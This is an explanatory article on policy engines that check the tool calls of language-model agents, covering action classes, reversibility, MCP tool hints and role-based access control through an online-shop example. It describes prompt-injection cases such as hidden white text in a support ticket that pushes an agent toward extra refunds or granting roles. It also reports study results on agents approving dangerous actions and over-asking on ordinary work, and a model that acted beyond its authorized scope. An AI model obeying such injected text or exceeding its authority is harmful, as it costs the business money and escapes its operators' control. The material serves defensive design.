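# Role and justification rules for write and destructive actions by language model agents

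## What a policy engine checks when an agent acts

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. The model only produces text. To look something up or change something, it writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back. Companies now connect agents to tools that edit files, send payments and delete records, so a bad tool call can send a wrong payment before anyone has read it.

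A policy engine is a separate program that checks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. It applies written rules to a description of the action and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask. An ask verdict sends the decision to a reviewer. Role and justification rules, one family of these rules, depend on the kind of action, whose authority the agent is using and what reason supports the action.

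Permission checks are much older than language models. RAND's *Access Controls* distinguishes authentication, which verifies a user's identity, from authorization, which verifies that the user has the appropriate access rights. A policy engine does authorization. Agents are a new kind of requester. Unlike a clerk in the refunds office, who has a contract and remembers last year's audit, a language model has only a few pages of text, some of which strangers may have written.

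The example throughout is an online shop whose support staff hand customer tickets to an agent with four tools. `read_order` returns what a customer bought, what it cost and where the parcel is. `update_address` changes where the parcel goes. `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card. `delete_customer` erases an account and everything attached to it, and the shop includes it because some customers ask for their data to be erased.

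### One refund, from text to money

Maria, who works in support, opens a ticket in which a customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the $38 back. She tells the agent to deal with it. The agent calls `read_order`, gets the details, and then the model produces this:

`issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=38.00)`

No money has moved yet. In an agent without a policy engine, the harness would parse that line, contact the payment service with the shop's own credentials, and the $38 would leave. In an agent with one, the harness holds the call. The place where it does so is the enforcement point, and from there a description of the proposed action goes to the policy engine, something like this:

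```
{
  "user":      {"id": "maria", "role": "support_staff"},
  "agent":     "order-support",
  "tool":      "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 38.00},
  "order":     {"age_days": 6, "paid": 38.00, "refunded": 0.00},
  "reason":    "parcel arrived broken, ticket 902"
}
```

These fields are not equally trustworthy. The model supplies the tool name, the arguments and the reason, and text it has just read may have influenced them. The user and the agent come from the login session, and the facts about the order come from the shop's database. If the harness let the model fill in the user's role or the age of the order, the check would be worthless, because a misled model could supply whatever values the rule required.

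Suppose the shop's refund rule resembles an example in *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, a tianpan.co blog essay on agent permissions. The order must belong to the same business as the user, it must be less than thirty days old, the amount must be under $500, and the user must have permission to issue refunds. Maria's request meets all four conditions, so the engine returns "allow". The enforcement point releases the call, the payment service sends the money, and the model receives a confirmation it can use to reply to the customer. If the model had written 3800.00 by mistake, the engine would have returned "deny", no request would have reached the payment service, and the model would have received a refusal. If the engine returns "ask", the call waits until a reviewer answers.

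Security engineers call the two parts of this arrangement a policy enforcement point and a policy decision point. According to tianpan.co, the pair comes from XACML, an older standard for writing access rules, and from the permission systems of cloud providers. The engine is the decision point and has no connection to the payment service, and the enforcement point contains no rules about refunds.

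The engine's verdict only affects calls that pass through the enforcement point. If the agent can also run shell commands, and those commands can read a configuration file containing the payment service's key, the agent can send the refund itself without the engine ever receiving a description of it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* therefore puts enforcement in the network as well as in the harness, at the places where requests go out. The design in tianpan.co's essay adds a check at the service that receives the call, because an attacker who controls the harness could otherwise forge its approvals.

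### Roles, defaults and ways around them

A role is a named set of permissions. Maria's role, `support_staff`, might let her read orders, change addresses and issue refunds up to a limit, while a manager's role also allows deleting customers. The shop writes its rules for roles and assigns people to them, so it doesn't have to rewrite the rules whenever somebody joins or leaves.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program should hold only the permissions its work requires. Under default deny, the engine refuses any call that no rule permits. If someone forgets to write a rule, a legitimate call is blocked and soon reported, whereas allowing calls by default could leave unauthorized access unnoticed for months. RAND lists both principles among the recommendations of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes standards for software security, along with checking permissions on every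 request. This check is important for agents because they may make dozens of calls in one session, and a login at the start doesn't establish that each later call is permitted.

Oracle has built a prototype that puts these ideas together. In its worked example, a user has permission to read and to delete files in the company's storage, and asks an agent for this month's sales report. The agent attempts three actions:

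- It reads `sales-report.pdf`. The action fits the request and company policy permits it, so it goes ahead.
- It tries to delete `sales-report.pdf`. The user could delete that file personally, but asked only to see it. The prototype fixes the scope of the request at the outset and blocks the call.
- It tries to read another team's private report. That might pass as a way of answering a request to read a report, but company policy does not let this agent open that file for this user, and a check in Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, stops it.

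By default, the policy engine denies anyone who belongs to no group with a role. This is an illustration from a vendor, Oracle, which gives no measurements for it. The blocked deletion is still a useful example because the agent's action was wrong even though the user had permission.

Privilege escalation means gaining the ability to do something beyond one's assigned authority. It can happen without anyone breaking into a system. Suppose the shop runs its agent under a single service account with every permission that any member of staff might need. If Maria, whose role does not include deletion, asks the agent to delete a customer and it uses the account's permissions to do so, she has exercised a manager's authority.

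The customer, who has no role at the shop, can attempt something similar through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The model may follow these instructions as if its user had given them. In the ticket about order 4417, the customer might add a line of white text below the photograph of the broken parcel, instructing the support agent to refund their last ten orders as well.

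If an injected instruction makes an agent request ten more refunds, the policy engine does not detect the instruction. It applies the refund rule to each request, so requests for orders older than thirty days fail. Any order that is recent and cheap enough passes, and the shop loses the money. The rules limit what an injected instruction can achieve, and how much they limit it depends on how strict they are.

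An agent can also make a harmful call without hostile input. Maria might ask the agent to merge two accounts that belong to the same customer, and the model might call `delete_customer` on the one with the order history. A filter that scans incoming text for attacks would not catch this, because her request contains no attack.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a permission

An obvious, simpler approach is for the developer to write a rule such as "never delete a customer without a manager's approval" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. This often works, but the prompt is "interpreted, not enforced", as tianpan.co puts it. The model receives the rule as text alongside Maria's request and the customer's email, and all three influence its output to some degree. No other component compares that output with the rule.

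An instruction in the system prompt also leaves no record of a decision. In the essay's example, a regulator asks a company to prove that its support agent did not open a particular customer's billing record on 14 March. The company had instructed the agent in its system prompt to keep out of such records, but the agent had a tool that could open them. The company can search its logs for what happened, but no entry records a decision about whether the agent could open that record. Even a refusal in the transcript is ambiguous. "I cannot help with that" may reflect a written rule or the model's training, and if it reflects training, a differently worded request might well succeed.

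Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how well a prompt alone restrains a model, as a baseline for a four-role gate that operates outside the model. Three hosted models (claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra) received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. Thirty actions were ordinary work, and 30 were plainly dangerous, such as deleting protected files or downloading a program and running it. Another 59 were disguised to evade the rules, for instance by spelling the path to a protected file in an unusual way. The remaining 31 involved tampering with approved actions or deliberately broken inputs. Of 2,250 attempted calls, 2,164 produced a decision that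 Jing could parse.

The models allowed 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations (349 of 447 decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. The five runs of each case agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases (73 to 107 of 150).

The paper's prominent 78.1% figure applies to unattended agents. The models could answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and Jing counted "ask" as permission, assuming that nobody is watching and the agent approves its own request. But the prompt told the models to ask. By this count, gpt-6-astra permitted every dangerous operation, and it never refused anything outright. Yet 32.7% of all its decisions were "ask", roughly 245 of 750 calls, and only 150 calls were plainly dangerous. Based on the totals alone, it could have asked for approval in every dangerous case. It probably did not, since Jing reports that this model took a bare "please execute this" as authorization.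 An attentive reviewer would lower the 78.1%, but the pooled figure does not show by how much.

The evidence is also limited because the models judged actions without carrying any out, which differs from being partway through a task. Jing tried only one wording of the prompt, and a better one might improve the results. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

The disagreement between runs is harder to dismiss, because it cannot come from the way Jing counted "ask". If "ask" and "execute" were the same answer, a model that never refuses would have agreed with itself every time. The models were also often needlessly cautious. On ordinary work, deepseek-v4.1-flash asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls, and claude-opus-5 did in 28.0%. A shop that relied on such a prompt would be interrupted over harmless address changes and could not predict what would happen to the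 next deletion.

Given the same facts and rules, a rule-based engine returns the same verdict for the same action, whichever model wrote the call. Its verdicts are predictable even when they are wrong, so a badly written refund rule will approve the wrong refunds every time. But somebody can read the rule, find the mistake and test the correction, which they can't do in the same way with a prompt.

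Better models may not remove the need for these checks. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it tended to work beyond its authorized scope without checking back.

The shop can keep the deletion rule in the prompt, but should not depend on it. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) sensibly proposes using prompts to express intent and authorization systems to evaluate access. An agent with the rule in its prompt will probably propose fewer calls that the engine has to block, which would make Maria's work go more smoothly.

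OWASP has turned this position into a requirement that an auditor can test. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a community-written catalogue of 191 requirements for AI systems, each with a level from 1, the baseline for every system, to 3, for settings such as critical infrastructure. Requirement C9.5.3 of version 1.0, the latest stable version, is in the chapter on orchestration and agentic security. In Jing's paraphrase, application logic or a policy engine must enforce access-control decisions for agent actions, and the model must never do so.

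Application logic is the simpler option, and it might be enough for a shop with four tools. An if-statement inside `delete_customer` that checks the user's role runs outside the model, so text in a customer email can't override it. A separate engine becomes more useful as the system grows. According to tianpan.co, hand-written checks stop scaling once there are more than about fifty tools and the conditions multiply across customers, kinds of data and roles. By then the refund limit is in several wrappers written by different people, and when a new compliance requirement arrives, nobody can find every place where the rule has to change.

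## Sorting actions into read, write and destructive

The engine must identify which calls delete customers before it can apply a rule such as "only managers may delete customers". It does this using the action class, a label for what a call does to the world. The simplest scheme has three classes. A read changes nothing, a write changes something, and a destructive action is a write whose effect the agent or its user cannot fully undo.

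The shop's developer could label the four tools by hand in a few minutes. `read_order` is a read, `update_address` is a write and `delete_customer` is destructive. `issue_refund` is harder to label, but it is also destructive by the definition above, because it puts the $38 in somebody else's account and the shop can't get it back without that person's help. This is true even though the refund erases nothing and only adds a line to the shop's own database.

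Careful labellers disagree about such cases. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 366 tools from the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other people's tools. They labelled a tool destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models with access to the source code applied this definition and agreed on 89% of the tools. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools. In every case where they differed from the models about destructiveness, the models had labelled the tool destructive and the people thought the action reversible or harmless.

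An agent connected to twenty outside MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol) may have hundreds of tools that nobody on the development team has reviewed. The team therefore needs a source other than its own knowledge to classify them as read, write or destructive.

### Going by the verb

The easiest way to classify an action is by the tool's name. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses the name in a defence against prompt injection for small language models. Its program takes the first verb of the tool's name and the first verb of its description and looks them up in two lists. The read list has 14 verbs: get, read, search, find, list, check, view, lookup, fetch, retrieve, return, show, query and count. The effect list has 31, including send, delete, create, cancel, update, pay, transfer, share, upload, publish, grant and revoke. A tool counts as a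 read only if both verbs are on the read list. If either verb is on the effect list, the tool counts as a write. Any other tool stays unclassified, and the program denies every call to it.

Under these rules, the classification of `issue_refund` depends on the wording of its description, because neither list contains "issue". "Send money back to the customer's card" makes it a write, but "Refund an order" leaves it unclassified. Maria then can't refund anybody until someone finds out why, which is annoying but doesn't lose any money.

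Xu and colleagues compared the lists with labels that a language model had assigned to the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The read and write labels matched for all 74 tools. Twenty-four of them belong to the suite used for development, so the other 50 are the fairer test.

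CapLite also sorts the arguments of each write. An argument that decides whom or what the write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or an account, has to match a value in the user's request. Message text, dates and on/off options do not have to match. Agreement was weaker here, at 57 of 79 arguments. Five of the mismatches were too strict, for example about the name of a new file. The other 17 were too loose, including those for the times of reservations and transactions and for the permission level on a shared file, which can determine whether a stranger can only view a document or also edit it. No argument that the model had labelled as deciding the target came out as free text.

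Tools outside benchmarks often have less clear names than benchmark tools. One called `sync_records`, for example, could read, write or delete data. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged possibly destructive tools by verb, description, declared hints and signs of a confirmation step. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They had built it to draw a sample, not as a defence, so the result doesn't measure how well CapLite's lists work. But it does show that a classifier that lets unfamiliar names through can miss most destructive tools.

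CapLite's verb lists have no destructive class, so "delete" and "create" are grouped together. This works for CapLite's purpose, which is to stop injected text from adding writes. It doesn't help a shop that wants to let staff create customers but not delete them.

### Going by what the author declares

A developer can attach four optional hints to an MCP tool's definition. Each hint is true or false and has a default value if the developer omits it.

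| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive and not merely additive | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

By default, a client (the program on the agent's side) should assume that a tool without hints writes, may make destructive changes and reaches the outside world. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) calls these defaults deliberately cautious.

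`destructiveHint` has a narrower meaning than it sounds. Its opposite is "additive", so a developer could honestly set it to false for `issue_refund`, since a refund adds a payment and overwrites nothing. The same is true of a tool that sends email. To catch either one, a client also has to check `openWorldHint`.

The larger problem is that the server supplies the hints. Someone who runs a malicious server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol doesn't check whether the hint is accurate. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it knows it can't trust. To address this, the specification calls all these flags hints and requires clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, says clients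 should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

Distrust of a server's hints matters most for `readOnlyHint: true`. This is the most useful hint because it lets the client skip a confirmation, but skipping it makes sense only if the hint is true. Acting on an unknown server's destructive hint is safer, since wrongly marking a harmless tool as destructive leads only to a needless question. An engine could therefore reasonably let an unknown server's hints raise a tool's class but never lower it. Model Context Protocol's post suggests using hints as one of several inputs to a policy engine, and leaving hard guarantees to network controls and sandboxes. In 39 of the 41 agent programs that Yao and colleagues examined, however, the destructive hint made no difference to whether anyone was asked for confirmation.

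Many tool definitions omit the hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from every server in the official registry that they could reach in July 2026. Of these tools, 26.0% had no hints. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in every field, apparently from a template. Without that publisher, the share lacking hints rises to 47.2%. Only 3.1% of tools had an applicable hint marking them as destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of the tools in a smaller random sample (1,626 of 2,766), and every server annotated either all of its tools or none.

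An engine that applied the defaults literally would treat every tool without declared values as destructive, including the ones that look up the weather. That would be safe, but it would exasperate the shop's staff.

### Going by what can be undone

The remedy is a registry, kept separate from the servers, in which someone who has reviewed each tool records its class and the reason for it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built one for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They replaced the three simple classes with five, ordered by how far the effect of a successful call can be reversed.

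| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Running a read query on a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | Saving a commit in Git, a version-control program |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to a state the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or draw on a budget approved beforehand | Creating a database table |
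| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorization | Changing rows with a write query |

The software that accompanies the scheme is simpler than this policy. It returns "ask" for R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

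Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The user or agent already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's intervention.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose Maria's agent changes the address on order 4417 and the change turns out to be a mistake. The agent can undo it if the shop kept the old address, the agent has permission to edit addresses, and the parcel is still on the shelf. Once the courier has the parcel, correcting the database doesn't help the customer. An audit log of address changes preserves the old address, but the agent may still lack permission to restore it and the parcel may already be gone.

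A sent message permanently fails the third condition. Deleting it removes the stored copy, but the recipient has already read it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that withdraws an offer after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier's action stands because none of the company's tools can undo it. The five-class scheme therefore classes delivering content to outsiders as R4 even where a delete button exists, and a company that adopts the scheme may not lower that class on its own systems.

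An action is harder to classify when it sends notifications as a side effect. Moving a calendar entry may email everyone invited, but the scheme classifies the move by how easily one can move the entry back. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the distinction between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

They also tested some of the undo procedures by running real Git and SQLite tools on small made-up files and databases. Undoing an ordinary Git commit with the documented command, a soft reset, restored everything they measured. When a merge was pending, the same command lost Git's record of the merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, the natural way to undo creating a table is to drop it. When they did this after someone else had added a row, the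 database matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was lost.

The tests ran each scenario on only two files or databases, too few to show how often undo fails in practice. But a single failure is enough to show that "commits are R1" needs a condition. An undo step should first check whether anyone has changed the same thing since, and stop if they have. In the file tests, such a policy preserved the later work every time, while restoring the whole saved file erased it every time.

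A company can lower the class of some actions by making its own backups. The classifier treats the call as R1 only after receiving confirmation that the backup succeeded. Otherwise, the call keeps its original class. This works well for edits to private files but less well for `delete_customer`, because the backup would keep data that the customer may have asked the shop to erase.

### Adding how bad it would be

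Reversibility doesn't measure severity, since emailing a typo to one customer is as irreversible as emailing the customer list to a competitor. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that controls agents' tool calls and includes severity in its labels. Every tool gets an action label, borrowed from Linux file permissions, and a sensitivity label, adapted from a US government standard for classifying information systems.

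An action is READ if it retrieves information without altering anything, WRITE if it modifies content or settings, and EXECUTE if it triggers behaviour that others can observe. Deleting a file is a WRITE, and sending a message is an EXECUTE. Sensitivity is LOW if the risk is negligible, MODERATE if the action may affect the user's status or the system's integrity without direct harm, and HIGH if it may cause irreversible harm or financial loss, or endanger someone's safety.

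Three more labels record where the tool acts (on the local machine, an external service or a physical device), whether its output is personal, and whether that output might contain hostile text. The hostile-text label is useful after a read. Opening a support ticket is harmless, but if the ticket might contain hostile text, an engine may need to be stricter about the agent's next actions.

Applied to the shop's tools, the three schemes would come out roughly like this:

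| Tool | CapLite's verbs | SEAgent's labels | Reversibility class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Read | READ, LOW | R0 |
| `update_address` | Write | WRITE, MODERATE | R1 until the parcel leaves, then R3 or worse |
| `issue_refund` | Write or unclassified, depending on its description | EXECUTE, HIGH | R3, since the customer would have to pay it back |
| `delete_customer` | Write | WRITE, HIGH | R4 without a backup |

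A program can apply the verb lists quickly and without human judgement, but SEAgent's labels require it. Ji and colleagues would prefer developers to supply the labels, though in their own tests a language model proposed them and people corrected them. The sensitivity scale also combines several questions, because HIGH covers both refunding two dollars and unlocking a front door. The reversibility classes take the most work per tool, but someone can test them by running the undo step, as the Git experiments did. A shop could use both the sensitivity scale and the reversibility classes, since Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility is no substitute for severity or authorization.

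### The same tool with different arguments

All of this becomes harder when one tool can do many things. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `query` that runs any SQL, the language of databases, and the agent submits these four statements:

```
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = 4417;
UPDATE orders SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 4417;
DELETE FROM customers;
SELECT erase_customer(311);
```

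The first statement reads a price, the second changes an address and the third deletes every customer. The fourth begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, but it calls a function the shop's developers stored in the database, which deletes customer 311. In the PostgreSQL database, a SELECT containing INTO can also create a new table. A rule that treats every statement beginning with SELECT as a read would misclassify both.

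A shell tool, through which the agent types commands to the operating system, has the same problem:

```
find exports -name "*.csv"
find exports -name "*.csv" -delete
cat new.csv > orders.csv
```

The first command lists files, and the second deletes them. The third starts with `cat`, which normally just prints a file, but the `>` makes it overwrite `orders.csv`.

The MCP hints can't express any of this because they are part of the tool's definition and stay the same for every call. Model Context Protocol's post lists runtime evaluation of hints among the questions for a new working group.

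Ji and colleagues mostly keep arguments out of their policies because an attacker may have manipulated the arguments, although their rule language can match patterns in them. The worry is reasonable, but an injected argument is still the argument that will run, so an engine that inspects it is checking the real action rather than a description of it. The danger is that the engine may misread the argument, for instance when an attacker spells a file path in an unusual way.

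Waghmare and Sufi handle this by giving each tool a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have, so `query` would start at R4. Ordered rules then lower the class for particular forms of argument, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the tool keeps its base class.

A lowering rule has to describe what is safe, because a statement can do damage without containing any dangerous words. For example, a rule that only checks for the absence of DELETE, UPDATE and DROP would pass `SELECT erase_customer(311)`. A safer rule might accept one SELECT statement on named tables, with no function calls and no INTO, and leave everything else at R4. The shop could also avoid much of the parsing by adding a second tool, `read_query`, whose database account has no permission to write.

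It is easy to make mistakes when writing such rules, even when that is the only task. During the registry's review, an AI assistant suggested R0 for `browser_find`, a tool that searches a web page, and overlooked an option that saves the results to a file. The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 rule checks, but the expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the code follows the rules and not whether the rules are correct.

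Even a pure read can have an effect through its arguments. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain a customer's details. CapLite therefore requires that a URL appear in the user's request even when the tool is read-only.

The schemes all treat calls they don't recognize with caution. MCP's defaults mark the tool as destructive, CapLite denies the call, and the reversibility classifier assigns R4. The argument for this is the same as for default deny, except that a deletion mistaken for a read can't be undone. A lenient default would also let an attacker escape a rule by writing the command in a form nobody had anticipated.

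### How far the labels can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry with the tools' own hints. They could verify hints for 481 of the 536 tools and translated them into classes by a fixed rule. Tools marked read-only became R0. Among the rest, open-world tools became R4, and closed-world tools became R3 if marked destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools (24.5%). It was stricter for 85 of them and more lenient for 33. No combination of hints yields R2 under this rule, so all 13 R2 tools with verified hints differed.

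Using the hints instead of the registry would change whether the engine prompts anyone for 61 tools. For 41 of them, the hints would trigger a prompt that is unnecessary under the registry. For the other 20, the hints would let through a call that the registry would hold. Ten of those 20 are rated R4 in the registry but marked read-only in the hints.

The registry is a draft that its makers wrote with AI assistance, so those ten, alarming as they look, are tentative. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools drawn from all five classes and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of information. His rating matched the registry's for only 75 tools, and was higher for 67 and lower for six. His review was also not very independent, because for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI's proposals in batches.

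The reviewer agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 tools it labels R0 or R4, the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 in between. Agreement was lowest for R1, where he confirmed one of the 31 labels and moved the other 30 tools up. The software starts asking for approval at R2, so if the reviewer is right, nearly everything the registry calls restorable should wait for a person. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who can reverse it. Those facts depend on the company, so a general registry can't include them.

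The last part of the study tests whether the classes would catch attacks that a plain read/write rule misses. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs, 1,046 from AgentDojo and 1,112 from tau-squared-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of the 2,158 runs, 949 contained a planted instruction, all of them from AgentDojo, and the other 1,209 were benign. For each policy, they counted the calls at which it would have made the agent stop and ask.

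The planted instruction achieved its goal in 47 runs. In 29 of them they could attribute the outcome to a particular call.

The tested policy adds a session guard to the five classes. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the replay, that list was empty, and visiting a web page counted as sending data out.

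| Policy | Attack actions held, of 29 | Questions in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The five classes hold all 29 attacks, 11 more than the crude rule about writes, with nine extra questions. All 11 come from AgentDojo's Slack tasks and are held only because the guard treats web visits as suspicious. When web visits are treated as ordinary reads, as in the last row, the five classes hold exactly as many attacks as the crude rule. A read/write rule that also treated web visits as suspicious would presumably have caught the other 11 too.

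The finer classes also did little to reduce the number of questions. Both policies would have led to 1,819 questions in the customer service runs. Simulated backups, which are supposed to let restorable edits through without a question, removed one question across all the benign runs. This replay doesn't show a benefit from using R1 and R2 instead of a plain "write", though there may be one in other kinds of work, such as editing documents.

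The recordings also come from only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old. The benchmarks' tools are not the 536 in the registry, so the researchers had to classify 106 more functions themselves. Each recording continued past the points where the policy would have asked, whereas a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next. The 29 out of 29 result means that the policy would have asked someone before each of those actions, but nobody knows how often they would have said yes.

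## Roles: whose authority the agent uses

An action class describes what a call would do, but the same deletion can be right for a manager and wrong for Maria. When a person clicks the delete button, the engine looks up that person's role. When an agent makes the call, the engine has to look up both the agent's role and the role of whoever assigned the work.

Role-based access control is the usual method for managing people's permissions. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined it as a family of models, and *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned the widely accepted parts into a draft standard. According to NIST, the US standards agency behind the draft, it became an American National Standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

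### Users, roles and sessions

In this model, a permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as issuing a refund on an order. One list (UA) records which users hold which roles, and another (PA) records which permissions belong to which roles. A session then determines which roles are active. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

```
UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES
PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES

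session_roles(s)       ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }
session_permissions(s) = ⋃ { permissions(r) : r ∈ session_roles(s) }
```

The third line means that users can activate only roles they hold, but they don't have to activate all of them. Suppose Priya is the shop's administrator and sometimes answers tickets. She can open a session with only `support_staff` active, and in that session she can't delete anybody. In the base model, she chooses which roles to activate. The last line gives a session every permission held by any of its active roles.

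Roles can also inherit from one another. If role r1 is senior to role r2, then:

```
permissions(r2) ⊆ permissions(r1)   and   users(r1) ⊆ users(r2)
```

The shop can make `manager` senior to `support_staff`. Every manager then also counts as support staff, so the shop needs to write the order-reading permission only once.

Both papers define a user as a human for simplicity, and mention that the definition could extend to autonomous agents. Each session belongs to a single user throughout. An agent's session involves both the agent and the person it works for, but the papers' model has no way to represent that person.

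### Keeping two duties apart

The model can also stop one person from holding too much authority. Suppose the shop wants one employee to request a large refund and another to approve it, so that fraud would take two people. Such a rule is called separation of duty, and it consists of a set of roles, rs, and a number n of at least 2. Under static separation, nobody may hold n or more of the roles in the set:

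```
for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n:   ⋂ { users(r) : r ∈ t } = ∅
```

For the shop, rs would contain `refund_requester` and `refund_approver`, and n would be 2. The shop then can't make the approver role senior to the requester role, because every approver would also count as a requester.

Dynamic separation lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them together:

```
for every session s:   | session_roles(s) ∩ rs | < n
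```

Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. Supervisors approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer, so this person has to drop the cashier role, which closes the drawer, before switching to the supervisor role.

Agents make both rules easier to get around. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation breaks down if one individual has two user identifiers. An agent's own identifier is almost a second identifier for whoever directs the agent. Maria could request a refund herself and tell the agent to approve it, and this would satisfy the static rule because the two actions are under different names. The dynamic formula applies to one session at a time, so it would also miss an agent that runs in a second session under Maria's name with the other role active. The shop should therefore apply these constraints to the person behind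 each call, whichever agent makes it. This would also stop two of Maria's agents from approving each other's requests.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose Priya opens the ticket about order 4417 and hands it to the order-support agent. The developers recently connected the agent to the shop's general administration server, which gave it two tools that nobody intended it to use. `change_price` changes a product's price, and `grant_role` gives a user a new role.

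In the simplest design, the agent inherits the user's role. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the documentation of a commercial platform for running agents, states that an agent acting for a user "authorizes as that user". This design needs no new roles, and the agent can never do more than the user could. But Priya can do everything, so her agent can call all six tools while it reads a stranger's email. Instructions hidden in white text in the ticket could lead it to call `grant_role`.

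The second design gives the agent its own role, which it uses for everybody. The shop would allow the four original tools, including `delete_customer`, because some tickets ask for an account to be erased. The agent then can't call `change_price` or `grant_role`, even for Priya. But Maria can delete customers through the agent, as she could through a shared service account, which is the classic confused deputy problem. The shop could remove deletion from the agent's role, but then managers couldn't use the agent for erasure tickets either.

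The third design requires every source of authority to permit the call:

```
P(effective) = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)
```

P(task) contains what this ticket needs. Here that is reading order 4417 and refunding it up to $38. With Priya as the user, the designs leave these tools open:

| Tool | User's role | Agent's own role | User ∩ agent | User ∩ agent ∩ task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Open | Open | Open | Order 4417 only |
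| `update_address` | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| `issue_refund` | Open | Open | Open | Order 4417, up to $38 |
| `delete_customer` | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| `change_price` | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| `grant_role` | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Priya's role removes nothing from the intersection, so the third and fourth columns are identical. For an administrator, only the task term prevents the agent from calling `delete_customer`. For Maria, the user term rules out deletion regardless of the task, and the first two terms of the intersection leave her three tools.

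One easy mistake in building this is to give Priya the agent's role on top of her own. A session adds up its active roles, so she would get the union of the two sets of permissions instead of their intersection. Another is to compare permissions as labels. If the agent's role contains "refunds up to $500" and the task contains "refunds up to $38", the labels differ and the intersection is empty, although a $38 refund satisfies both. The engine should test each call against each of the three sets of limits and permit it only if it passes all of them.

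*OPA for Protecting AI Agents and Agentic Stacks*, a blog post from the authorization vendor Permit.io, contains a worked version in Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent. The policy allows a call only if the agent's role includes the tool, the user may also use it, and any parent agent had it within its own limits. It also requires that everything belong to the same customer organization and that the delegation from the user hasn't expired. The post describes this as an intersection, but it leaves out the task. The sample request includes a task name and a list of tools that the user delegated, but none of the rules use either field. An agent with that policy could use any tool that its role and its user's permissions both allow, whatever the user had asked for.

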